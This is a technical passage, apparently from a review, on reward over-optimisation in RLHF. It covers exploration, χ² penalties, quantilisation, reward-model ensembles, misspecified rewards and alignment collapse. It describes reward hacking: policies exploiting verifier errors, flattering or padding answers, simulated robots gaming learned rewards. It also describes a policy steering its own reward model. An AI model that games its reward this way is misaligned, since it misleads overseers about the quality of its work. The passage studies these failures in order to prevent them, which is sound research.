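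Li and Yan prove that the policy has at least a 15% chance of staying half a point or more below the best achievable value for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds. If r_max is 1, that is about 11,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and more than 10²¹ at β = 0.02, which they cite as typical for InstructGPT.

Comparing each new answer with one from the reference policy fails to distinguish between good answers if the reference policy is poor. Suppose it nearly always gives an answer worth 0, while two better answers are worth 10 and 8. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the answer worth 10 loses to the poor one about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the answer worth 8 loses about once in 3,000. Almost every comparison has the same outcome, so it would take thousands to tell the two better answers apart. Comparing them directly would take far fewer, because the answer worth 10 would win 88% of the time.

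Li and Yan's own scheme compares an answer from the latest policy with one from the policy before it, and also updates the calibration policy each round. As the policies improve, so does the standard that new answers have to beat. The scheme's performance is measured by regret, the total over all rounds of the gap between the best achievable value and the value of the policy in use. Over *T* rounds, regret grows in proportion to

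T^((β+1)/(β+2))

apart from logarithmic terms. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero. At β = 0.1, reducing it to a tenth takes about 126 times as many rounds, and at β = 1 it takes 1,000 times as many.

According to Li and Yan, this is the first regret bound for online RLHF that is polynomial in all the model's parameters, whereas earlier bounds grew exponentially with some of them. It assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and that true scores lie within a known range. It covers only a fixed list of answers with no prompts, and when β is above zero it needs a further assumption about how far the reference policy departs from human preferences.

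The bound includes the square of the number of possible answers, because the analysis treats each answer as unrelated to the others. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token answers, so the bound guarantees nothing useful for a language model. In practice, the result is useful for choosing which pairs of answers to compare.

### How many judgements exploration saves

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four ways of choosing pairs. They used Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, to write 100 answers to each prompt, and each method picked two of these for judging. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro replaced human judges, choosing between answers with Bradley–Terry randomness. Gemini Nano stayed the same throughout. To measure progress, the researchers used the newly trained reward model to pick the best of 100 answers, then checked how often the simulated judge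 preferred that answer to an ordinary Gemini Nano one.

| Method | How it picks the pair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | At random | Slowest |
| Boltzmann | Favours high scores from a single reward model | Best of the methods tried without uncertainty estimates |
| Infomax | Largest disagreement within the ensemble | Very good early, then well behind double Thompson sampling |
| Double Thompson sampling | Favourites of two randomly chosen members | Best overall |

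Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 comparisons to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. It also outperformed Boltzmann sampling, which is more relevant to the five-answer example because Boltzmann sampling worked best at settings where it mostly compared the current favourites.

The researchers also followed the scores of two answers to one prompt. The simulated judge preferred the first answer 57.5% of the time. With Boltzmann sampling, the second answer came to score higher and still did after 40,000 comparisons. With double Thompson sampling, the second answer also scored higher for a time, but the ensemble's estimates of which was better remained uncertain, and the system eventually corrected the mistake. The researchers selected this single case, but it shows how an ensemble can help a system recover.

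Asghari and colleagues later trained the language model as well, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. They updated both the language model and the reward model after every 64 comparisons. They used infomax to choose each pair from 16 answers by the current language model, and a judge based on Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the answers in place of people. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched standard RLHF with 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers.

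Infomax worked well here, although it had fallen behind in the earlier experiment, possibly because the current policy wrote the candidate answers. As training went on, there were therefore fewer poor answers to waste judgements on.

The tenfold saving comes only partly from the choice of pairs. The method also kept the policy and the reward model up to date and included a change that stabilised training. A version with these features that chose its pairs at random also did much better than standard RLHF, and infomax improved on it further.

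Asghari and colleagues predict that the saving in comparisons will reach a factor of 1,000, with one million comparisons achieving the same result as a billion. They extrapolated this figure from curves fitted to an experiment with 200,000 training prompts and one comparison per prompt, so the prediction for standard RLHF goes 5,000 times beyond the data. They also report that earlier work on active exploration achieved twofold to fivefold savings, which is hard to reconcile with the tenfold saving in the 2024 paper.

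All these reductions are in the number of simulated judgements, and a simulated judge does not tire or struggle with difficult questions. If the most informative pairs are also the hardest for people to judge, the reductions with human judges will be smaller.

### Saving labels and reducing over-optimisation

A method that needs fewer labels does not necessarily make strong optimisation safer. To test whether it does, researchers would train reward models on equal numbers of passively and actively chosen comparisons, optimise a policy against each model with increasing strength, and see whether true quality peaks later or falls less. The main experiments in these two papers did not include this test. Dwaracherla and colleagues always selected the best of 100 answers, and Asghari and colleagues plotted win rates against the number of comparisons, not KL divergence.

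Their results are still indirect evidence. At a fixed strength of optimisation, a higher win rate under the simulated judge means that the reward model picks better answers. How much this can raise the peak depends on the value of extra data. A tenfold saving in labels makes 10,000 chosen comparisons as useful as 100,000 passive ones. If every answer suits every prompt, the formula that Aouad and colleagues derived for passive data implies that this raises the ceiling on true quality by only about 11%. A large saving in labels may therefore improve the best achievable policy only slightly.

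It also matters which answers are judged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a reward model must be reliable in the regions that optimisation will reach, as well as accurate on existing labels. Double Thompson sampling directs judgements towards those regions, whereas infomax may not. Neither is likely to find an error that all members of the ensemble share. If every member overrates apologetic answers by the same amount, the error causes no disagreement between them, so it does not lead infomax to select those answers for judgement. Judging the current policy's most likely answers would expose this error, so uncertainty-directed exploration works best as an addition to ordinary retraining.

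Asghari and colleagues prevented a collapse during training by changing the training signal, not by exploring. They report that earlier online RLHF methods improve for a time and then become much worse. In their own set-up, the signal for an answer was at first its predicted chance of beating the other answer, minus one half, so an answer with a 70% chance received +0.2 and its rival −0.2. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. A nudge of 0.05, for example, would change these signals to +0.25 and −0.15. The nudge also worked when the pairs of answers were chosen at random. It is unclear whether the collapse was over-optimisation or an instability in training, because the paper's main results do not separate the two.

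### Exploring without new judgements

Many training methods encourage a policy to vary its answers but collect no human judgements of the new ones. The added variety can help if the reward is accurate and good answers are rare. If the reward is faulty, wider sampling also gives the policy more chances to find answers that the reward overrates.

A common technique adds a bonus for diversity to the reward. *Poly-EPO* (2026) works out when this reinforces a wrong answer. Suppose right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and every answer also earns λ times a diversity score *d*. Training makes an answer more likely if it earns more than average. If the policy is right with probability *p*, a wrong answer meets this condition when

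d > average d + p/λ

With λ = 0.5 and a policy that is right 10% of the time, a wrong answer gains if its diversity score is more than 0.2 above average. Once the policy is right more than half the time, no wrong answer can gain, because the required score exceeds the maximum of 1.

This protection depends on an accurate reward. A wrong answer that the reward marks as right earns 1 + λd, as a right answer would. If it is unusual, it earns more than a common right answer, and the bonus speeds up its spread.

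In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case by training language models on mathematics problems with a coin toss deciding the reward for each answer. They tracked entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over answers. Clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can change a token's probability, made entropy fall in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Without clipping, entropy rose and accuracy often improved.

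However, more exploration did not reliably produce better results. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model also improved with clipping. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, then dropped sharply around step 150 as the updates became too large. When the Qwen model trained on harder problems, its accuracy fluctuated but improved little. Chen and colleagues conclude that entropy does not determine performance. They think models that already answer most problems correctly are more likely to benefit from random rewards, although other researchers attribute such gains to flaws in evaluation.

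Random rewards contain no systematic errors for a policy to exploit, so the late drop in accuracy is caused by unstable training, not over-optimisation. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a reward that does have such errors. A program checks each answer and accepts every correct one, but also accepts some wrong ones, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs. Suppose training raises the share of answers that the program accepts from 50% to 80%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 50%. The reward rises, but the share of all answers that are correct falls from 45% to 40%.

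Moya and colleagues prove that no amount of further sampling can reveal whether the program is accepting wrong answers. They compare two situations in which the program accepts the same answers, but all of them are correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The policy generates the same answers with the same probabilities in both and receives the same rewards, so the training records are statistically identical. Any alarm based on these records would go off equally often whether or not the program was accepting wrong answers. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on these records can be guaranteed to make wrong answers rarer without also making correct ones rarer.

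The proof allows any rule of correctness that fits the program's decisions. Outside knowledge, such as an expert's understanding of the task, could rule some of these out, and so can an audit, in which someone checks whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues audited some accepted answers and used the results to adjust training. In their language-model experiment, training on the program's reward alone made correctness fall as reward rose, and the audit-based adjustment reversed the decline.

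## Limiting optimisation when the model is uncertain

Exploration and audits both need people to judge outputs. When that is too slow, expensive or dangerous, developers can accept that the reward model has errors and optimise less, either everywhere or only where errors are likely. They give up some improvement by doing so, and how much depends on the rule they use to limit optimisation.

### KL penalties and early stopping

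The simplest rule is early stopping. Developers save the policy at intervals during training, have people compare samples from the saved versions, and keep the version that does best. For best-of-n, they can do the same with increasing values of *n*. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the best setting the hacking threshold, and lists four ways true reward can change as optimisation gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the last case, stopping at the first drop would miss the later rise.

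A KL penalty needs no judgements during training, but someone has to choose its weight β. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained policies against single reward models and needed β = 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, but a penalty of that weight significantly lowered the final gold score.

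The penalty prevents so much useful improvement because it depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, not on whether the reward model is wrong there. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that a policy should move away from the reference where the reward model is reliable.

### A penalty that grows faster for rare answers

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence gives a guarantee that KL divergence does not. It is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the new policy's answers, minus 1, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. An answer that has become a million times as likely therefore counts a thousand times as much under χ² as one that has become a thousand times as likely, but only twice as much under KL.

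Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. If the correlation is ρ, and both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)] / ρ

To see why, we can write the standardised proxy as ρ times the standardised true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error *e*, which has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. The proxy gain is then ρ times the true gain plus √(1 − ρ²) times the average of *e* under the new policy. That average is at most √χ² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and rearranging gives the bound. The bound holds only if the new policy never does anything that the reference policy would never do.

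The bound leads to a training objective:

maximise proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − ρ²)

where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. This objective rules out the earlier policy that exploited a heavy-tailed reward with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats, because its χ² divergence is about 900,000. With ρ = 0.9 its proxy gain of about 9 standard deviations incurs a penalty of over 400.

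Laidlaw and colleagues tested the χ² penalty in RLHF, using a larger reward model as the true reward. The median true reward was 16.94 with the χ² penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced the score to 9.16. The χ² penalty's advantage over KL was 0.13, about half the standard deviation between the KL runs (0.27). The researchers also chose the best penalty weight for each method using the true reward, which developers would not have.

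The choice of what to penalise mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy rewarded low spending on insulin, while the true reward was the patient's health. A policy can give nearly the usual dose at every step and still let blood glucose drift far outside the healthy range. With a KL penalty on each step's action, the true reward was no better than the reference policy's (−73,400 against −72,600). With a χ² penalty on how often the policy reached each combination of state and action, it improved to −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward.

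Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that has a given correlation, ρ, with the proxy. The method's weak point is that no one can measure ρ without the true reward. They report no principled way to choose it, and settled on values from 0.3 to 0.9 in different tasks. A low value makes the policy very cautious. They can reduce the caution by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, but this helped less when the true reward used features missing from the list.

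### Choosing at random among the better options

Quantilisation limits optimisation without a penalty. The procedure is:

1. Draw many outputs from the reference policy.
2. Rank them by proxy score.
3. Keep the top fraction *q*.
4. Choose one of these at random.

Quantilisation chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction *q* of outputs, so no output, harmful or not, becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. Best-of-*n* has the same limit with *n* in place of 1/*q*, but quantilisation gets better results under it. In the earlier example, where one answer in 1,000 was bad but scored highest, quantilisation with *q* = 0.1 and best-of-10 both return a bad answer 1% of the time, but quantilisation has an expected true value of about 1.13, compared with 0.98 for best-of-10.

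The worst case that Liu and colleagues derive shows how small *q* can safely be. They prove that true gain is at least

ρ · proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · (χ² − proxy gain²))

For quantilisation χ² is 1/q − 1. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the guarantees are as follows, in standard deviations.

| Fraction kept | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain, ρ = 0.9 | Guaranteed true gain, ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
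| 50% | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.52 | 1.39 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 0.18 | 1.50 |
| 1% | 2.67 | −1.78 | 1.29 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | −10.67 | −1.10 |

A more accurate proxy therefore justifies stronger selection, but only up to a point. The guarantee is also very conservative. If the proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent of true value, true gain would keep rising through every row of the table, and a developer who stopped at the top 20% would get less than half the gain from selecting the top 0.1%.

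A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a post by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, doubted that random choice helps at all. The commenter argued that if we ranked every possible arrangement of the Earth's atoms by value, most of the top 1% would still be worthless. Demski replied that quantilisation samples from plausible actions, so a robot's reference policy would be closer to random motor commands than to random arrangements of atoms. The protection still depends on the reference policy, because the quantiliser may often do harm if that policy does.

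### Scoring by an ensemble

Penalties on divergence discourage all unusual outputs, including good ones. A lower-confidence bound instead reduces the score of each output according to how uncertain the reward model is about it:

cautious score = estimated reward − λ × uncertainty

Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is one measure of uncertainty. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the models' scores: their mean, their minimum, and their mean minus λ times their variance. The table applies all three to invented scores from five reward models, with λ = 0.5. Suppose people prefer the plain answer to the other two.

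| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Flattering | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Needless list | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If the models' scores are averaged, one faulty model can be enough to rank the flattering answer above the plain one. The two cautious rules prevent this. None of the three rules helps with the list, because every model overrates it.

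Coste and colleagues tested the rules on a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label answers to 46,000 prompts. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The five reward models in each ensemble, mostly with 44 million parameters, differed only in the random initialisation of the final layer and the order of the training data.

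With best-of-n, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation up to *n* = 12,500, but the mean did when labels were noisy. All three rules gave higher final gold scores than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation, but prevented it only with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. A single reward model needed twenty times that weight.

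With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5 times during training when the policy maximised the mean score, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. The first policy was moving towards answers that some members overrated, while the second mostly avoided them.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google soon reached a less hopeful result with human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining.

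All 25 reward models for a given task and size had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons but scored optimised answers differently. Two models with different pretraining picked different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. With the largest reward models on a summarisation task, best-of-n beat the starting policy in 85.3% of comparisons using a single reward model, 87.3% using an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% using an ensemble with separate pretraining, as judged by an even larger reward model.

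Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after reinforcement learning about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. On another task, where the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Every ensemble member gave higher scores for these changes, so the ensemble showed little disagreement.

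Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way. This can reconcile their result with the earlier one. Differently initialised models make different errors when label noise is random, which a cautious rule can catch, but they all make the same error when the human data has a consistent bias, such as a slight preference for longer summaries.

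Reducing the computing resources an ensemble needs tends to make its members more alike. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts several final layers on one shared network and uses the lowest of their scores. According to a survey in *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles resist over-optimisation better if their members also adapt the layers below the final ones. Researchers have not agreed on the best rule for combining members' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum was generally worse than other rules, though most differences between rules were small. In Liu and colleagues' RLHF test, an ensemble improved true reward only slightly over the reference policy.

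### Measuring unfamiliarity directly

An answer can be unlike anything in the training data even if all reward models agree on its score. *From Curiosity to Caution* measures how unfamiliar an answer is with a small second network, trained on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. This network predicts less accurately on unfamiliar answers, so its squared error can serve as the uncertainty in the cautious score. Robotics and game-playing researchers have long used the same error with the opposite sign, as a bonus for exploring.

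The predictor was trained only on answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), then tested on those and two harder sets. Each entry shows the highest accuracy at any *n*, followed by accuracy at *n* = 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
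| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on familiar problems. On the harder sets, it worked best without the reward model, by picking the most typical answer, which suggests that the reward model's scores made the selection worse there. Typical answers also follow the required format, which may explain some of the gain. In one case, the reward model had ranked a correct, properly formatted answer 976th out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to first.

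The choice of representation also mattered. At the same penalty weight, accuracy on GSM8K at *n* = 512 was 81.0% when the second network predicted the reward model's representation and 74.9% when it predicted the output of a random network.

A method by Huang and colleagues puts a χ² limit on the whole distribution of selected answers. Its accuracy keeps improving as *n* grows, but *From Curiosity to Caution* notes that it seldom beats ordinary best-of-n with the best choice of *n*. A developer who can find that *n* by checking true quality may therefore gain little from the extra protection.

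### Whether uncertainty about values is itself a remedy

Some researchers hope to avoid such limits by having the system assign probabilities to many candidate value functions and choose the action with the highest expected value. If the probabilities were right, they would already account for every way a proxy might overrate an action. *AISC team report*, a 2023 post by an AI Safety Camp team, accepts that a system with such ideal beliefs would avoid Goodhart's law as far as its knowledge allows.

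In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski argues that real systems cannot rely on averaging over several proxies to make strong optimisation safe. If strong optimisation is dangerous for a proxy that is roughly right, it is also dangerous for a weighted average of such proxies, because the average is just another roughly right proxy. The average may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski sees no reason to expect that it will never fail.

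Suppose a system gives the true value function a probability of 40% and divides the rest among wrong ones. A moderate plan is worth 5 under every function. An extreme plan is worth 0 under the true function and 10 under all the others. The extreme plan has the higher expected value, 6 against 5, so the system chooses it even though its true value is 0. Without further assumptions, the true function is certain to have some influence on the choice only if its probability is above one half.

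Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticising, replied that this assumes value declines gradually. If losing something essential is a disaster, the extreme plan might be worth −20 under the true function. Its expected value is then −2, and the system chooses the moderate plan. Demski agreed that such assumptions could help, but not that they solve the problem. The candidate functions must still include one that gives the disaster a very low value, and the system has the least evidence about which functions are right for rare, extreme plans.

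Another commenter argued that a system unsure of its values would ask before acting on a plan that at least one plausible value function rated very badly. The true function need not be among the candidates, as long as some candidate rates a plan very badly whenever the true one would. Demski replied that asking questions has drawbacks and eventually stops being informative, after which the system would optimise whatever mixture of candidates remains.

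The experiments with ensembles mostly support Demski. Scoring by the mean is a simple form of maximising expected value, and it led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy. Scoring by the minimum lets a low score from any one member count against an output, but it doesn't discourage needless lists if no member scores them low. Larger and more varied sets of candidate functions might do better, although *AISC team report* warns that good starting beliefs are hard to specify and exact updating may require too much computation.

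Demski had earlier thought that Bayesian reasoning at least overcomes regressional failure, but withdrew this claim in the post. Demski thinks calibration does address it, by correcting estimates that have regularly proved too high. A system can learn such corrections only for scores it has often seen tested.

### When to be optimistic and when to be pessimistic

Optimistic methods raise the scores of uncertain outputs and pessimistic methods lower them, so the two would conflict if applied to the same decision. Optimism suits collecting data, when mistakes do little harm and someone will judge them, while pessimism suits acting on the model when mistakes are harmful or will go unnoticed.

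In the earlier example with five answers, C has a known value of 5 after three tests. D has an estimated value of 4, with a standard deviation of 2. Adding one standard deviation raises D to 6 and puts it first, while subtracting one lowers D to 2, so the system still chooses C.

| True value of D | Pessimism | Optimism, if someone judges D | Optimism, if nobody judges D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Loses 2 points on every reply | Gains 2 points on every reply | Gains 2 points on every reply |
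| 1 | Loses nothing | Loses 4 points once | Loses 4 points on every reply |

Trying D loses one point on average, because D's estimated value is one point below C's value. If someone then judges D, the system can keep using it if it is better and return to C if it is not. With normally distributed uncertainty, having that choice gains about 0.4 points on average on each later reply, which makes up for the lost point after three replies. Without the judgement, trying D brings no later gain to offset the loss.

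Developers can therefore use both an optimistic and a pessimistic policy. The optimistic policy writes answers for paid judges, who see the bad ones before any user does. The pessimistic policy is trained on the resulting judgements and serves the public. Using the pessimistic policy for both jobs would avoid some bad answers but leave D untested. Coste and colleagues collected all their labels in advance, and left open whether ensembles help as much when developers keep refitting the reward model to new labels.

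The division is harder to maintain when an action can only be tried in the real world. An insulin controller can test unusual doses on simulated patients, but a test on a real patient could do serious harm before anyone judged the result. With real patients, the cautious choice may be right even during learning, although it means never finding out whether a better treatment lay outside the data.

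## When new data does not correct the model

Refitting a reward model to new human judgements may not correct it, even if people can safely judge any output and always judge correctly. The model may be unable to represent what people want, or the policy may keep producing outputs that do not expose the error.

### A model that lacks the right feature

A reward model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the true objective. More comparisons then give a more precise estimate of the best-fitting parameters, but those parameters are still wrong, and they depend on which answers people compared.

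Suppose a reward model measures only the length of an answer. People value each hundred words of information at one point, and each hundred words of padding costs half a point. If information and padding vary independently, the best score per hundred words, fitted by least squares, is

(variance of information − ½ × variance of padding) / (variance of information + variance of padding)

| Source of the compared answers | Variance of information | Variance of padding | Best score per 100 words |
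|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 4 | 1 | +0.7 |
| Policy optimised for length | 1 | 4 | −0.2 |
| Half the pairs from each policy | 2.5 | 2.5 | +0.25 |

The score of +0.7 makes the policy write longer answers, which it can do by padding them. Refitting to the padded answers alone gives −0.2, so the policy shortens its answers and may cut information too. Pooling the data gives +0.25, which rewards padding again. Fitting a model that measured information and padding separately would give the correct values, 1 for information and −0.5 for padding, from any of the three datasets.

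A misspecified model can even get the direction of a preference wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a prompt with four possible answers, divided into two groups, for which no Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce people's choices. When people compare answers from different groups, their choices favour the first group on balance, measured in log-odds. Yet the Bradley–Terry model that best fits unlimited comparisons of the reference policy's answers gives the first group the lower average score.

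*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that the reward model can be misspecified even if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, because the network may be unable to represent their true scores. The paper proposes adding a second model that predicts choices directly, without scores, to make the fit less noisy. This makes better use of a limited dataset, but some misspecification can remain. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) analyses RLHF and DPO with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and bounds each method's remaining loss by how far its models fall short of representing the truth.

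### Features that only happen to match

A reward model can have all the features it needs and still rely on the wrong ones. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training. An agent can learn to run right instead of learning to collect the coin. Direction is a spurious feature, one that correlates with success in the training data but does not cause it. This differs from misspecification because examples with the coin elsewhere would reveal the mistake.

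Ordinary accuracy tests can miss mistakes in a learned reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* treats the learned reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature. If the relationship between the two differs between the preference data and deployment, optimisation can favour unacceptable outputs that have the spurious feature.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this on simulated robots. For each task, the researchers trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons that a program had labelled according to the true reward. The model's inputs included everything the true reward depended on.

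| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so the failures came from the learned rewards, not the reinforcement learning. In the feeding task, almost all the training examples showed the spoon approaching from in front of the patient. The reward model learned to reward reducing the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. The robot could therefore raise its score by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward in the data, so the robot folded its arm and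 spun.

More data helped with some tasks but not others. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%, but success at scratching only from 0% to 1%.

Tien and colleagues also misspecified the reward model by hiding information about the food from the feeding robot. Success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed this information.

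They then collected new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten runs from the latest policy, compared these with one another and with the original runs, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. The reward model remained accurate on test comparisons, but the policy still performed poorly.

This result is discouraging for exploration, since a robot that moves a spoon behind someone's head produces the evidence needed to correct its reward model. But the experimenters kept training the same policy, whereas *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found steady improvement when each round restarted from the reference policy. The robots may have been unable to recover even if their reward models improved. A run that restarted the policy would have helped to show whether the failure came from the reward models or the policy.

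Developers can also create comparisons that change one feature at a time. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) proposes using a language model to rewrite answers, either to improve or worsen one attribute that matters, such as accuracy, or to change only attributes that should not matter. Training on both kinds of rewrite should teach the reward model which differences to ignore. The method depends on the language model identifying the attributes correctly, so it may miss a spurious feature that nobody has thought of.

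### How the policy affects its own reward model

In iterated RLHF, the policy determines which answers people judge, and so affects the next reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that ignoring this influence can keep the reward model wrong. The paper treats the process as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads by setting its parameters θ, and the reward model follows by choosing the parameters φ*(θ) that minimise its loss *L* on the resulting answers.

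Let *J* be the policy's expected score minus its KL penalty. A small change in θ affects *J* directly, by making some answers more likely, and indirectly, by changing the data and therefore the reward model. The chain rule gives

total gradient = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

Standard training uses only ∂J/∂θ, the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the remaining product the parameter-steering term. To calculate it, they use the fact that refitting brings the loss to a minimum, so ∂L/∂φ = 0 for every θ. Differentiating this condition gives

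dφ*/dθ = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂φ∂θ

The calculation assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum.

They then show that following the total gradient is the same as ordinary training with a different reward:

effective reward of *y* = r(y) + g · I(y)

Here I(y) is how the reward model's parameters would shift if answer *y* had slightly more weight in its training data, and *g* is the direction of parameter change that raises the policy's average score fastest. An answer therefore gets a bonus if judging it would raise the policy's future scores, and a penalty if judging it would lower them.

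Overrated answers will often be penalised, because their scores fall once they are judged. Gauthier and colleagues therefore expect a policy that takes account of its influence to correct itself, but they do not prove this in general. Such a policy maximises future scores, and it could also raise them by giving answers that lead the reward model to overrate other answers. For example, people might rightly prefer a polite, correct answer, and the refitted model might then give higher scores to polite answers that are wrong.

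### Alignment collapse

Without the parameter-steering term, the policy may move on to a new error each time refitting corrects the last one. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse.

The process can also settle on an error that persists even when the judgements are correct. Suppose people value an answer at 1 point per unit of content and do not care about flattery, but the reward model gives 1 point per unit of content and 0.5 per unit of flattery. The policy maximises this score minus a penalty equal to a quarter of the sum of the squared amounts of content and flattery, so it gives an answer with 2 units of content and 1 of flattery. The reward model scores this answer at 2.5 before the penalty, but people value it at 2.

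Refitting by gradient descent lowers each weight in proportion to the amount of that feature in the answer. The weight on content falls twice as much as the weight on flattery, so their ratio stays at two to one. The next answer therefore has the same mix, and the process repeats until the weights reach 0.8 and 0.4. The policy then gives 1.6 units of content and 0.8 of flattery. This answer's score equals its true value of 1.6, so further refitting doesn't change the weights.

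The reward model now scores the policy's only answer correctly, but it still rewards flattery. With the correct weights, the policy would give an answer worth 2. More judgements of the current answer cannot reveal the error in the weights, but a judgement of an answer with a different mix of content and flattery could. The model would give an answer with 2 units of content and no flattery a score of 1.6, although it is worth 2, so refitting on that judgement would raise only the weight on content. This reward model can represent the true objective, so the error persists because the policy does not explore.

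Gauthier and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear reward model and a policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer. In their version, true value peaks at one answer. Refitting changes the size of the weights but never their direction, and under certain conditions on the training settings, the policy settles beyond the best point it could reach in that direction.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

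Foresighted policy optimisation (FPO) adds the parameter-steering term back into training. Calculating it exactly is impractical for a large network, because it requires inverting an enormous matrix. Gauthier and colleagues instead estimate how training on an answer would change the score of that same answer. If the reward model minimises squared error, the corrected score is

r − γ · (r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

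where *U* is the answer's true value, γ is the strength of the correction, and ‖∇r‖² measures how easily training changes the answer's score. Suppose γ‖∇r‖² is 0.5 for two answers. One scores 3 but is worth 1, so its corrected score is 2. The other scores 2.5 and is worth 2.5, so its score does not change and it now ranks first.

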